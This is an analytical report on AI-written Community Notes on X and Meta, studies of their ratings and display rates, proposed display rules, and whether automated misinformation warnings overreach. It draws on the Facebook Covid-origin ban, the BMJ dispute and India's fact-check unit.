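Purnell expected AI to produce 10% to 20% of all notes by mid-2026, but in June a single AI writer produced 40%.

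Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day, from human and AI writers combined, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but perhaps not all, because X also introduced its more lenient scoring model during that year. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September, the number of displayed notes from everyone else had fallen by about 11% over the year. This rough estimate suggests that human writers' output did not grow and may have shrunk.

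The Community Writer's notes reach posts that people haven't written notes for. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no proposal from a human writer and 30% had none from AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative to the AI's note. But some people may not have noticed the post or may have given up competing with a faster writer.

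### Are the AI notes any good?

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first field test. Their AI writer used one model to search the web and X for evidence, and another to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. It skipped about 29% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and about another 7% because it lacked evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

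Contributors rated the AI notes higher. Li and Bakker estimate the advantage at about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among both neutral and left-leaning raters. They estimate only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, though they describe the preference as extending across the political spectrum. Some of the advantage may come from sourcing. The AI notes cited Reuters and the BBC more often, while people were more than four times as likely to cite posts on X.

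Although the AI notes got better ratings, X displayed a smaller share of them than of the human notes. Other studies, including *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite.

| Study and period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
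| De and colleagues, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. Purnell compared AI notes with all human notes, including those on obscure posts and warnings about cryptocurrency scams, as did De and colleagues. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that their AI had also chosen, all of which users had already flagged. On those posts, human notes did twice as well as human notes in general. AI notes may therefore seem better in the larger datasets in large part because the AI worked on posts where a note was likely to succeed.

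Li and Bakker's AI notes were often at a disadvantage because they appeared later than human notes. On posts that attracted both kinds of note, people had written 66% of theirs before the AI note appeared, since the AI had to wait for users to flag the post. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two notes tied 71% of the time.

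AI writers are weaker at recognising when a post needs no correction. In Purnell's data, contributors who rejected an AI note gave "note not needed" as a reason 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It could not run a reverse image search or check for SynthID watermarks, so a writer with those tools might do better.

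All these comparisons measure contributors' approval, not accuracy. Requiring approval does stop some errors, and contributors blocked AI notes found by CJR that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021. But the Community Writer uses a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained on what contributors had previously found helpful. Such training should produce clear, neutral, well-sourced notes. It could also produce notes that merely sound right to busy volunteers, and only an independent check of the displayed notes could show how often that happens.

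### More notes than contributors can rate

AI can now draft a note for almost any flagged post, but a person still has to read the post, open the sources and give a rating. If this takes a minute and a half, as Purnell assumes, contributors spent about 6,900 hours in seven months deciding that particular AI notes were unnecessary.

X was already losing volunteer writers. Indicator reported in 2025 that only 29% of the people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. The share of notes that X displayed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. To see whether rejection drives people away, the researchers compared writers whose first note had scored just above or just below 0.40. Having that note displayed made people 5% more likely to write another. This effect is small, so rejection explains only part of why writers leave, but a queue full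 of AI notes could leave more human writers without a decision on their notes.

Many notes now fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes in "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, which is in practice the minimum for display. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had met every condition in the core model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had a high enough mean residual to pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Most of them were unlikely to get more ratings. Among notes at least 180 days old, 69% had received no further ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

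SpaceXAI designed the Community Writer around this shortage. One model predicts which posts could get a note that is displayed, and others reject weak drafts. After submitting a note, the software tracks its ratings and can delete it if it is doing poorly after as few as three. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. Purnell found a similar pattern among the earlier AI writers, which used 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for human writers. Those figures also reflect which posts the writers chose, but they show that AI notes can be added without using up the raters' capacity.

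Asking contributors for more effort has worked less well. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions published by early May. Revision improved the notes, particularly when contributors challenged the main claim in a draft, but only 1.8% reached helpful status. The typical collaborative note attracted five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Each revision also needed new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

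Collaborative notes may still be useful for posts that have no other proposed note, which made up 76.5% of the posts they covered. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, so that a note would at least not have to collect ratings from scratch each time it is improved.

### Displaying notes by precedent

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when its ratings are stronger than those of notes X has displayed before. The rule describes each note with eight measurements, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. It would display a note if all of these were true:

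- The note does at least as well on all eight measurements as at least five notes that X had already displayed.
- No note that contributors had rejected does at least as well as this one on all eight.
- Its total support is equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

The rule compares a note's ratings with those of earlier notes, whatever their subject. A note about a flood can qualify because its ratings are stronger than those of five notes about football. Under this rule, a favourable rating can never count against a note, although it can under X's formula.

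Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have displayed 105,019 of them, while X displayed 91,670. The two sets had 69,074 notes in common. If X also displayed the 35,945 notes that only the rule selected, it would display 39% more notes.

Laprevotte judged the quality of the extra notes using ratings from contributors whom X had picked at random, who are less likely to have sought out a subject they feel strongly about. They rated the extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as for notes that only X's system displayed (86.5%). The figure was higher, at 92.0%, for notes that both systems displayed.

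The gain in speed was smaller. When both systems displayed a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The average gain was 9.3 hours because some notes wait a very long time under X's system. A typical note would therefore still appear after much of the damage was done, and the rule's main benefit would be wider coverage.

About a third of the extra notes that the rule displayed early no longer qualified once all their ratings were in. If X rechecked the extra notes until their status locked and withdrew those that no longer qualified, 22,351 would remain. Random raters found these helpful 91.0% of the time, about as often as the notes X itself displayed. Some readers would already have seen the withdrawn notes. A replay also cannot show how displaying a note earlier would change its later ratings, so X would have to test the rule on live posts.

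Purnell's simpler suggestion is to send contributors first to notes by writers with good records. In the R Street data, 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings for a decision. If they succeeded as often as the same writers' notes that did get a decision, 6,193 would appear, more than doubling the number of AI notes displayed. This estimate is probably optimistic, because contributors may have ignored many of these notes for good reasons. Favouring writers with good records would also make it harder for newcomers to earn one.

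### Notes that never reach agreement

Purnell counted 22,499 AI notes in "Needs More Ratings". Of these, 7,040 had too few ratings. A filter had blocked the rest, about 69%, because their support came mainly from one side. Some of the blocked notes might pass if more people from the other side rated them, but more ratings won't help the others, because the two sides disagree about them.

This affects political posts most. In the R Street data, X displayed only 5.7% of human notes on politics and 15.8% of AI notes. The higher rate for AI notes suggests that neutral wording and good sources can win agreement even on divisive subjects, although AI writers could again have picked the easier posts. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes; X never showed users the notes on 74% of those posts. Another analysis found that about half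 of notes concerned culture, lifestyle and other light subjects.

A high threshold for approval blocks partisan attacks, but also accurate notes that one side dislikes. An accurate note about an election can be rejected because the false claim it corrects has divided people. Lowering the threshold would let more of these accurate notes through, but it would also weaken the main reason to trust the notes that appear. Professional fact-checkers have an advantage because they can publish a finding that half the audience rejects.

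Coordinated raters can also fake agreement or block it. In simulations that the Oversight Board cites, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could stop helpful notes they targeted from being shown. Laprevotte cites other work in which accounts appeared to bridge a political divide but were acting together. This problem may grow because AI agents make large numbers of accounts cheaper to run.

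In Laprevotte's tests, adding the precedent rule to X's system made notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's system alone. But five accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%. A platform that considers false notes worse than missing ones might reasonably reject the rule.

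### Meta's version

Meta built its notes system from X's published algorithm and introduced it in the United States in 2025, when it ended its partnership with fact-checkers there. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Every note must include a link. Meta admits people from a waiting list gradually and at random, which makes it harder for an organised group to join at the same time.

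Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note on Meta's platforms does not affect a post's distribution or advertising income. Notes can also cover opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers generally could not rate. But the author of a post currently cannot appeal a note, even if it misrepresents the post's meaning.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to let AI systems submit notes, although people may use AI to help write them. The Board fears that AI writers could introduce bias into neutral-sounding text, and that systems trained on similar data could crowd out minority viewpoints. These concerns are reasonable, but excluding AI writers leaves Meta with fewer ways to cover posts that volunteers miss. In September 2025, Meta reported that it displayed only about 6% of proposed notes.

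In March 2026 the Board advised Meta on expanding the system to other countries. It took no position on the expansion in principle, but it doubted that notes could meaningfully address harmful misinformation, because few notes appear and those that do appear late. It recommended leaving out countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access. It said Meta should hold off in countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks until it could show that its safeguards worked. The Board also urged caution around elections and in places with many languages.

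Some of the Board's concerns are about the design of the bridging algorithm. It uses a single scale of viewpoints, so it can represent only one division in a society, but in India, for example, divisions of religion, caste, language and party overlap. If two large groups usually disagree but share a prejudice against a small one, a hostile note about the small group could count as agreement across their divide. The scale might not be political at all. An expert told the Board that it could reflect whether contributors like memes or a particular football star, if that best explained their ratings. Experts also told the Board that an algorithm could use several scales, so better design could reduce this problem.

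Meta accepted the Board's recommendation in part in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026. It promised to consider the criteria and keep the Board informed about its plans. Its Latin American tests began three months later, and the Board has since asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with notes.

### Notes across the web

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes from social media to the whole internet. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. A browser would show a small card beside a questionable claim, with context, sources and a button for rating the note. AI would write the notes, and another AI would predict which of them a large majority of readers would find helpful. A note could appear before anyone had rated it, but readers' ratings would be used to check the predictions.

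Showing notes based on predicted approval would remove the wait for ratings, but people would no longer decide which notes appear. On X, if an AI note gives the wrong date for a protest, contributors can block it before the public sees it. Under Forethought's proposal, readers might see the mistake first and correct it afterwards. The arguments about when a probability justifies a warning would then apply to every note.

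Forethought estimates that a note would cost between 1 and 10 cents per post. It assumes that an AI model would use about 1,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge by, to decide whether a post needs a note, research it and write the text. This is probably too low for a careful system. The Community Writer, for example, has two models that can each draft up to three notes, and then runs several checks on the drafts. But even at a dollar per post, a note on something with 100,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader, though checking every obscure post would be much harder to justify.

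Forethought expects the harder problems to be social. The notes would do the most good if nearly everyone saw them, but most people won't install a tool to check what they read, and those who do may need it least. It therefore suggests building notes into browsers and platforms that people already use, or giving the tools to experts whose work reaches a wider public.

Readers would also need some way to tell which notes to trust, because anyone could build a rival system that attached slanted notes to the same pages. X publishes its code and data, so its contributors can see who agreed with whom, but a browser company might not publish either.

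## When automated warnings overreach

A warning system overreaches when it acts beyond what its accuracy, subject matter or authority justifies. On X, a note appears on a post only after people who usually disagree agree on it, which leaves most misleading posts without one. Software that added warnings without anyone's approval would reach many more posts, but whoever ran it would decide, post by post, what millions of readers should doubt.

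### Four tests

A system fails on accuracy if its warnings are wrong too often. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good a correct warning does. An average can hide a high error rate for one kind of warning. Suppose a platform issues 900 warnings about recycled photographs, 98% of them correct, and 100 about political claims, 60% of them correct. About 94% of all its warnings are correct, but two in five of the political warnings are wrong.

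An automated warning overreaches if it judges something nobody can settle, such as an opinion, a joke, a prediction or an open scientific question. Gautam Patel, then a judge of the Bombay High Court, considered a government fact-checking rule in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters* (Patel, 2024). He noted that under Indian evidence law a court can find a fact proved, disproved or "not proved", which means that the evidence supports neither conclusion. A checker that can only answer "true" or "false" cannot correctly label a claim that is "not proved".

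A system overreaches if its response is stronger than the evidence supports, for example if it hides a post that is only doubtful. The response includes everything that happens to the post and its author, not just the wording of the label.

Finally, a system fails on accountability if nobody answers for its warnings, for example when it gives no reasons, allows no appeal, or is controlled by an interested party. Even a correct decision can fail in this way. If a platform reduces the distribution of a false post without telling anyone, the author has no way to find out or object.

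### The case for automated warnings

The argument for letting software issue warnings has three premises:

1. The system is accurate enough for the warnings it gives.
2. A warning leaves readers free to read, believe and share the post.
3. Whoever runs the system is accountable for it.

If all three premises are true, warnings help readers, take nothing from them, and come from somebody who has to correct the mistakes. Critics have good objections to each.

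Measuring accuracy requires an agreed answer, and many posts don't have one. Even the professionals Renault and colleagues hired often disagreed. Patel thought the Indian rule was aimed at material such as challenges to official figures on poverty or doubts about what happened in a border skirmish. He placed this material between plainly true statements, such as that the Thames runs through London, and hopes and opinions, which he considered neither true nor false.

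Defenders can reply that a platform could let software label only recycled footage and invented quotations, and leave disputed statistics to people. Whether a photograph is older than the event in its caption has a definite answer, even if the caption is political. The first premise then holds, but only for this narrower system. Much of the genuine but misleading material that did the most damage in the Facebook vaccine study would get no automatic warning.

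The second premise relies on the idea that a label adds speech without removing any. Full Fact (2025) calls fact-checking "more speech, not less". Patel rejected the Indian rule but agreed in part, writing that nobody could stop the government from countering any information as strongly as it wished.

Many labels, however, not only add speech but also reduce how many people see a post. Meta, for example, reduces the distribution of posts rated False. Covering a post with a warning can have a similar effect. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts about Covid-19 in March 2020, based on around 4,000 fact-checks. People who saw the warnings did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. Facebook gave no comparison group, and people skip many posts anyway. But if the warnings caused even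 half of those skips, a mistaken warning would keep a large part of the audience from seeing a sound post.

The best answer is to judge each measure separately. A sentence under a visible post restricts nobody, so the second premise holds for it. The premise is doubtful for a cover over the post, and false for reduced distribution, because readers can't choose to read a post that never reaches them. To justify a cover or reduced distribution, a platform needs a different argument, based on the harm the post would do.

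Labels also give platforms an advantage over ordinary critics, who have to reply below a post or write elsewhere. A platform can attach its view to the post itself, and the author can't remove it. Defenders of labels respond that showing a post unmarked is also the platform's choice. Khaled Mansour, a member of Meta's Oversight Board writing in a personal capacity for Full Fact, argues that platforms should label potentially harmful content better and stop their recommendation systems from amplifying it.

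Mansour's argument is strong for posts that a platform recommends to strangers and weaker for posts from people a reader has chosen to follow. It shows that a platform shares responsibility for what its software promotes, but not that a warning is the better choice in a particular case. An unmarked post is treated like most others, while a warning singles out one author, so whoever adds the warning should have to justify it.

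Some people rely on competition to support the third premise. The R Street Institute argues that users who feel misled will move to other platforms and that advertisers avoid appearing beside false content, so companies have good reasons to provide accurate context even without a legal duty. It cites X's investment in Community Notes as an example. But users and advertisers can react only to mistakes they notice. Readers rarely know that a label was wrong, and an author may never learn that a post reached fewer people. Users who leave a platform also leave behind the people they follow there. Accountability therefore has to come from the design of the system as well as from the market.

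### Warning people for their own good

Even an accurate and accountable system would try to change what people believe without asking them first. Interfering with people's inquiry in this way for their own good is what philosophers call epistemic paternalism. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in a 1991 article, with juries as one of his main examples. Judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past misconduct, because jurors may give it too much weight. Goldman thought this kind of control could be justified when it led to more accurate conclusions.

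Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the idea at greater length in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argued that people are too confident in their own judgement to reliably correct their biases, so someone else sometimes has to do it for them. Research on checking gives this some support, since readers seldom look anything up, least of all when a story seems easy to judge.

The classic opposing argument, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong. The opinion may turn out to be true, or partly true, and even a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. But Mill wanted people to contradict opinions they thought were false, so his argument counts heavily against removing content or reducing its distribution, and hardly at all against adding a note that gives reasons.

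In the Indian case, the government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, compared the state to a legal protector of citizens who can't protect themselves. He denied that this was condescending, arguing that technology had blurred the line between truth and falsehood for everyone. Patel replied that keeping citizens from error was not the government's business, and that citizens had a duty to keep the government from error. *Citizens Have Right To Free Speech* (Benwal, 2024) reports that another judge, Atul Chandurkar, held that citizens have a right to free speech but no "right to truth" that the state could claim to enforce.

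Some disagreement remains over how Mill applies. *The Right to Truth*, a commentary on the Indian ruling published by Law and Other Things, interprets Mill as allowing the state to interfere when a person's actions affect society. It distinguishes the state from the government of the day, which is temporary. That distinction matters for warnings because a government in office has more to gain than a court or an independent agency from calling its critics wrong.

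Many warnings aren't paternalistic, or not mainly. A warning on a false rumour about a murder suspect protects people a mob might attack, and a reader who has switched on scam warnings has asked for them. The charge of paternalism applies best to default warnings meant only to correct the reader's own beliefs. Goldman's defence of those depends on the person in control having better judgement than the audience, so it doesn't cover a checker like the one in the earlier example, whose warnings are right 27% of the time.

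### Facebook and the origin of Covid-19

Three disputes show how the tests work. People made the underlying judgement in each, but the same problems would arise and spread faster if software made it.

| Test | Facebook's ban on "man-made" claims | The label on the BMJ's report | India's fact-check unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Unknown | Right about an omission, wrong on details | No record |
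| Subject matter | Fails | Borderline | Fails |
| Force | Fails | Mild rating, threatening messages | Fails |
| Accountability | Mixed | Fails | Fails |

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook added to the list of claims about Covid-19 and vaccines that it removed. Rosen records that the additions included the claims that the disease was "man-made or manufactured", that vaccines cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than being vaccinated. Facebook could remove accounts, pages and groups that repeatedly shared any of them. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim that the disease was man-made, because investigations into its origin were continuing.

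Facebook had treated an open question as settled, though its reversal did not show that the virus was man-made. Its list gave that claim the same penalty as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Large studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, but investigators still lacked direct evidence of where the virus came from. Because of the wording, a moderator or a matching program working quickly could also easily confuse a post about a laboratory accident with a claim that someone had made the virus, even though a natural virus can escape from a laboratory.

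Facebook had milder options. It said in the same announcement that fact-checkers could still review claims outside the list, and that it would label and demote any they rated false. A note that nobody had established the origin, with a summary of what most specialists thought, would have been accurate in both February and May. Associated Press (2021) quoted one reaction to the reversal, that "we don't know yet" is the best current answer to some questions.

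Facebook was more accountable than a company that demotes posts in secret, because it published the rule, its date and its reversal. But in neither announcement did it offer to restore the posts and accounts it had removed while the rule was in force. The reversal also came as President Joe Biden ordered intelligence agencies to step up their work on the virus's origin, after his administration had spent months playing down the laboratory theory. The timing suggests that Facebook was following official opinion as well as the evidence. A company that relies on official bodies to define falsehood will tend to repeat their mistakes, as would an AI checker that prefers official sources.

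### The BMJ's report on a vaccine trial

On 2 November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published allegations of poor research practices at Ventavia, a contractor on Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial. The allegations came from Brook Jackson, who had worked at Ventavia for two weeks. Eight days later Lead Stories, one of Meta's fact-checkers, published a check that rated the article "Missing context". According to Lead Stories' later account, *Context Matters* (2022), the journal then called the check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

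Dean Miller (2021), the managing editor, defended the rating in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*. He pointed out that the allegations concerned three of the trial's 153 sites, a fact the BMJ's headline did not mention. Opponents of vaccination were sharing the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. Miller also complained that the article had not given Pfizer, Ventavia or the American drug regulator a chance to respond.

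Coombes and Davies (2022) responded in *Facebook versus the BMJ*, the journal's own account, that Lead Stories had not identified any errors. Lead Stories had called the journal a "news blog", stamped "Flaws Reviewed" across a picture of the article and put "hoax-alert" in the web address of its check. The BMJ contacted the companies and the regulator only after publication.

Lead Stories was right that the scale mattered. A reader deciding whether to get vaccinated would want to know that three sites are only 2% of 153, although sites differ in size. But nearly every article omits something, so "missing context" can become an objection to emphasis rather than to fact. Lead Stories went too far when it noted that Jackson did not "express unreserved support for covid vaccines". Her opinion of vaccines might justify examining her evidence carefully, but it couldn't show whether Ventavia had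 followed the trial's rules.

The rating was the mildest available, and Miller said it brought no loss of reach or advertising income. But Howard Kaplan, a retired dentist who had posted the article in a private group, wrote that Facebook was threatening to make his posts less visible. Other readers said they could not share the article at all. Administrators of one group received a message calling the article "partly false", a harsher rating than the one Lead Stories had chosen. Alan Duke, Lead Stories' editor-in-chief, conceded to the BMJ that Facebook's messages could sound "overly aggressive and scary", but said his organisation couldn't change them.

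When the BMJ tried to have the label removed, each organisation sent it to another. Lead Stories declined to withdraw its check and told the journal to take up the wording with Facebook. Meta advised the journal to appeal to the fact-checker. The institute that runs the International Fact-Checking Network referred it back to Facebook. The BMJ could therefore appeal the rating only to the organisation that had given it. Coombes and Davies report that Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, objected that there was "no accountability structure", although she thought fact-checking was far better than simply removing content.

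Meta's payments to Lead Stories made this worse. Lead Stories disclosed them and said that Meta had no influence over its conclusions. Gary Schwitzer, who reviews health journalism, told the BMJ that contractors were still under pressure to find problems. Nobody has shown that this affected the check of the BMJ's article, but an independent appeal would have made that suspicion matter less.

That autumn, Instagram told users who tried to tag Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, that its account had posted false content. Cochrane suspected a combination of automated errors and malicious reports from users. The fact-checker Lead Stories thought the block was probably wrong and alerted Meta, which had lifted it by 23 November. Cochrane told the BMJ that it never received an explanation. Most people whose accounts software wrongly flags don't have Cochrane's large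 following or a fact-checker willing to help them.

### India's government fact-check unit

In April 2023 the Indian government amended its internet rules to let a fact-check unit identify "fake, false or misleading" information about the central government's business. Platforms would have to make reasonable efforts not to host such material or risk losing safe harbour, the legal protection that usually spares them liability for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and associations representing editors and magazines challenged the rule.

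Two judges disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. A third sided with Patel, who had ruled against it, and the Bombay High Court struck it down that September in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024). The majority found its terms vague and overbroad, and its restrictions disproportionate. They also thought platforms would delete lawful posts to protect themselves. Gupta (2024), in *Judgment Matrix*, compares the three opinions and shows that both judges in the majority objected to the government judging its own case.

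One of Patel's examples raises a problem for any checker. Suppose a foreign report accuses an Indian company of manipulating its share price, newspapers cover the report, and the government calls the information false. Patel asked whether "the information" would mean the claim that the report exists or the accusation itself. It is easy to confirm that the report exists, but establishing whether the accusation is true may take years of investigation. A unit that labels the whole article false has not identified which claim it is judging. Patel also noted that the rule would let the government suppress an article online while the identical text stayed in print, a distinction unrelated to whether the text is true.

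The dissenting judge, Neela Gokhale, thought words such as "false" and "misleading" had clear ordinary meanings. In her view, the rule did not cover satire or opinion, platforms could add a disclaimer instead of removing a post, and anyone wronged could go to court. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* adds that she considered the challenge premature because it rested on fears of misuse. The unit never had a record to examine because the Supreme Court suspended its creation in March 2024.

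Gokhale's point about evidence is fair on accuracy, but it doesn't answer the objection to the rule's design. Even if its verdicts were correct, the government would still be deciding which criticisms of itself could stay online. Her point about disclaimers is more important. If the rule had only asked platforms to display the government's reply, it would have been much closer to the counter-speech that Patel accepted, but he found that the words "not to host" ruled out that reading.

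In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the ruling, according to Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* (2026). Chief Justice Surya Kant said that online misinformation could be dangerous, but that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. A legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2024) agreed that the rule was overreach and argued that the High Court should have gone further.

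### Meta's decision in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. His two main reasons concerned accountability and force. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, and that the programme had become a tool of censorship.

The fact-checkers answered two days later in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They said they had never had the power to remove posts or accounts. Meta had decided how to label and demote what they rated false, and had ignored suggestions for less intrusive labels. Meta had also required the fact-checkers to pass annual impartiality reviews, and had praised the standards behind those reviews. The letter argued that Community Notes could work alongside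 fact-checking instead of replacing it.

The fact-checkers have the better argument on censorship. If Meta thought demotion went too far, it could have kept the ratings and stopped demoting posts. Its new notes don't affect a post's distribution, but Meta also changed who makes the judgement, which wasn't needed to answer the censorship complaint. Meta says its rules on removing dangerous misinformation remain unchanged, so it has kept its most forceful power.

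The charge of bias is harder to settle. Full Fact says that Meta gave no proof of it and had described the programme to the British government only weeks earlier as a "key part" of its work against misinformation. In the 2022 midterms, fact-checkers covered right-leaning narratives more often than left-leaning ones, though the type of claim explained much of the gap. Passing an impartiality review doesn't rule out bias in the choice of claims. Outsiders could have tested the accusation with Meta's years of data on what its partners rated, but the fact-checkers complain in their letter that the company shared very little of it with them or with independent researchers.

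The programme also protected politicians from false claims. Meta exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking, against the fact-checkers' wishes, but fact-checkers could still check posts about them. In early 2025, Full Fact checked 17 false or misleading claims about British politicians. In one, somebody had altered a photograph so that a Labour MP's placard read "rapists welcome" instead of "refugees welcome". Another was a fake post in the name of an MP who then belonged to Reform UK.

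Politics probably influenced the timing of Meta's announcement, which came shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump said it was "probably" a response to threats he had made against Zuckerberg. A political motive doesn't make Meta's criticisms wrong, but it shows that a private company's warnings can depend on who holds power. The decision affected fact-checkers well beyond the United States, because nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world's total, belonged to Meta's programme in early 2025, according to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025).

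### What American and European authorities have done

The American government has mostly acted against efforts to counter misinformation. On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order that forbade federal officials to take part in unconstitutional restrictions on Americans' speech, and accused the previous administration of pressing platforms to suppress views it disliked. Full Fact reports that in April the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, abruptly ended dozens of grants for studying misinformation. Vice-President JD Vance had called misinformation an ugly Soviet-era word and suggested that people who used it wanted to tell others what to think.

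According to Jacobson, Nina Jankowicz listed further measures in a speech to fact-checkers in June 2026, including denying visas to researchers, lobbying against European regulation and opening congressional investigations that she considered punitive. Jankowicz is not a neutral witness, since she led a federal board on disinformation until critics who called it censorship forced her out in 2022.

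None of these measures bans a platform from labelling a post, but they make it riskier to study misinformation or counter it. Officials may have a legitimate reason to stop government agencies from pressuring platforms, but the accountability test also applies to pressure in the other direction. Fact-checkers regularly examine the president's statements, so his administration has an interest in whether their verdicts appear, much as the Indian government did in claims about its own work.

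The European Union has moved in the opposite direction, mainly by regulating procedure. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to public debate and elections, but does not require platforms to label every false post. In July 2025, a voluntary code on disinformation, which includes commitments to work with fact-checkers, became part of the Act's framework. X had left the earlier version of the code in 2023.

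The Act's rules on individual decisions deal more directly with overreach. A platform that removes or demotes a post generally has to tell the user why and whether it used automation. The user can complain to the platform, which must not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. In principle, this gives European users what the BMJ lacked. However, a label that doesn't reduce a post's reach may fall outside these rules, so users may have the weakest right of appeal against the mildest warnings.

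Some European measures are far more forceful than a label. Lithuania's broadcasting regulator has blocked more than 1,000 internet domains for violating EU sanctions against Russia, a Lithuanian minister told the fact-checkers' conference that Jacobson covered. Blocking a whole domain also blocks any accurate page on it. The regulator's legal basis is the sanctions, not a verdict on each claim, so a high accuracy rate in fact-checking would not be enough to justify the blocks.

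### Safeguards

Showing sources is the easiest safeguard to add. If a warning quotes the evidence and links to it, a reader can see that a note about the September 11 attacks has nothing to do with a burning cathedral. Requiring sources also means the system must have some evidence, and a warning based only on a detector's score would have to be labeled that way. But few readers open links, and an AI system can cite a page that doesn't support its verdict. Sources help most when somebody has a reason to read them, as the post's author usually does.

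Appeals let that person act on what they find, but they work only if the platform tells people about its decision. In October 2026 an Indian high court ruled on government orders to take down social media posts. The rules did not require anyone to inform the affected users, but the court held that notifying them was essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). The same reasoning supports telling authors when a platform reduces their distribution. The BMJ case adds the requirement that someone other than the original checker should decide the appeal.

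Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Suppose a platform issues 100,000 warnings and 10,000 are mistaken. If 5% of the wrongly warned authors appeal and all of them win, the platform records 500 errors and could report an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 10%.

Published error rates should therefore come from random samples. If independent reviewers check 400 warnings chosen at random and find 90% correct, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A platform could do this every month, with separate samples for politics, health and conflict, since an overall average can hide a high error rate in one category. It would also need to sample unlabelled posts to estimate how many falsehoods it misses, which takes many more reviews because false posts are rare. The reviewers should include people with different political views, and the platform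 should publish their disagreements along with the result.

A platform needs to measure its error rate and also offer appeals, because knowing the error rate doesn't help someone whose content was wrongly flagged, and people who don't know they have a case won't appeal.

Letting readers switch on warnings themselves largely removes the objection about paternalism, because they have agreed to them. They could choose who supplies the warnings and how sure the software must be before it interrupts. Someone researching a family illness might want a warning whenever the software is more than 30% sure of a problem, while someone reading political jokes might set the threshold at 95%. A writer whose work is flagged loses little, since choosing a critical guide is no different from choosing a newspaper. Reduced distribution could work the same way if it affected only the feeds of people who asked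 for it.

Many people would never switch on optional warnings, just as about half the people with a ChatGPT button seldom pressed it. Optional warnings also can't protect third parties, because people preparing to join a riot started by a rumour are unlikely to have switched them on.

As a compromise, a platform could show warnings by default only for claims that the evidence has clearly settled, and make warnings about disputed claims optional. The default warnings would include sources, and users could turn them off. The platform would still have to decide which claims are settled. Facebook got that wrong in February 2021, so the list of settled claims should be public, with a date on each entry and a way for outsiders to challenge it.
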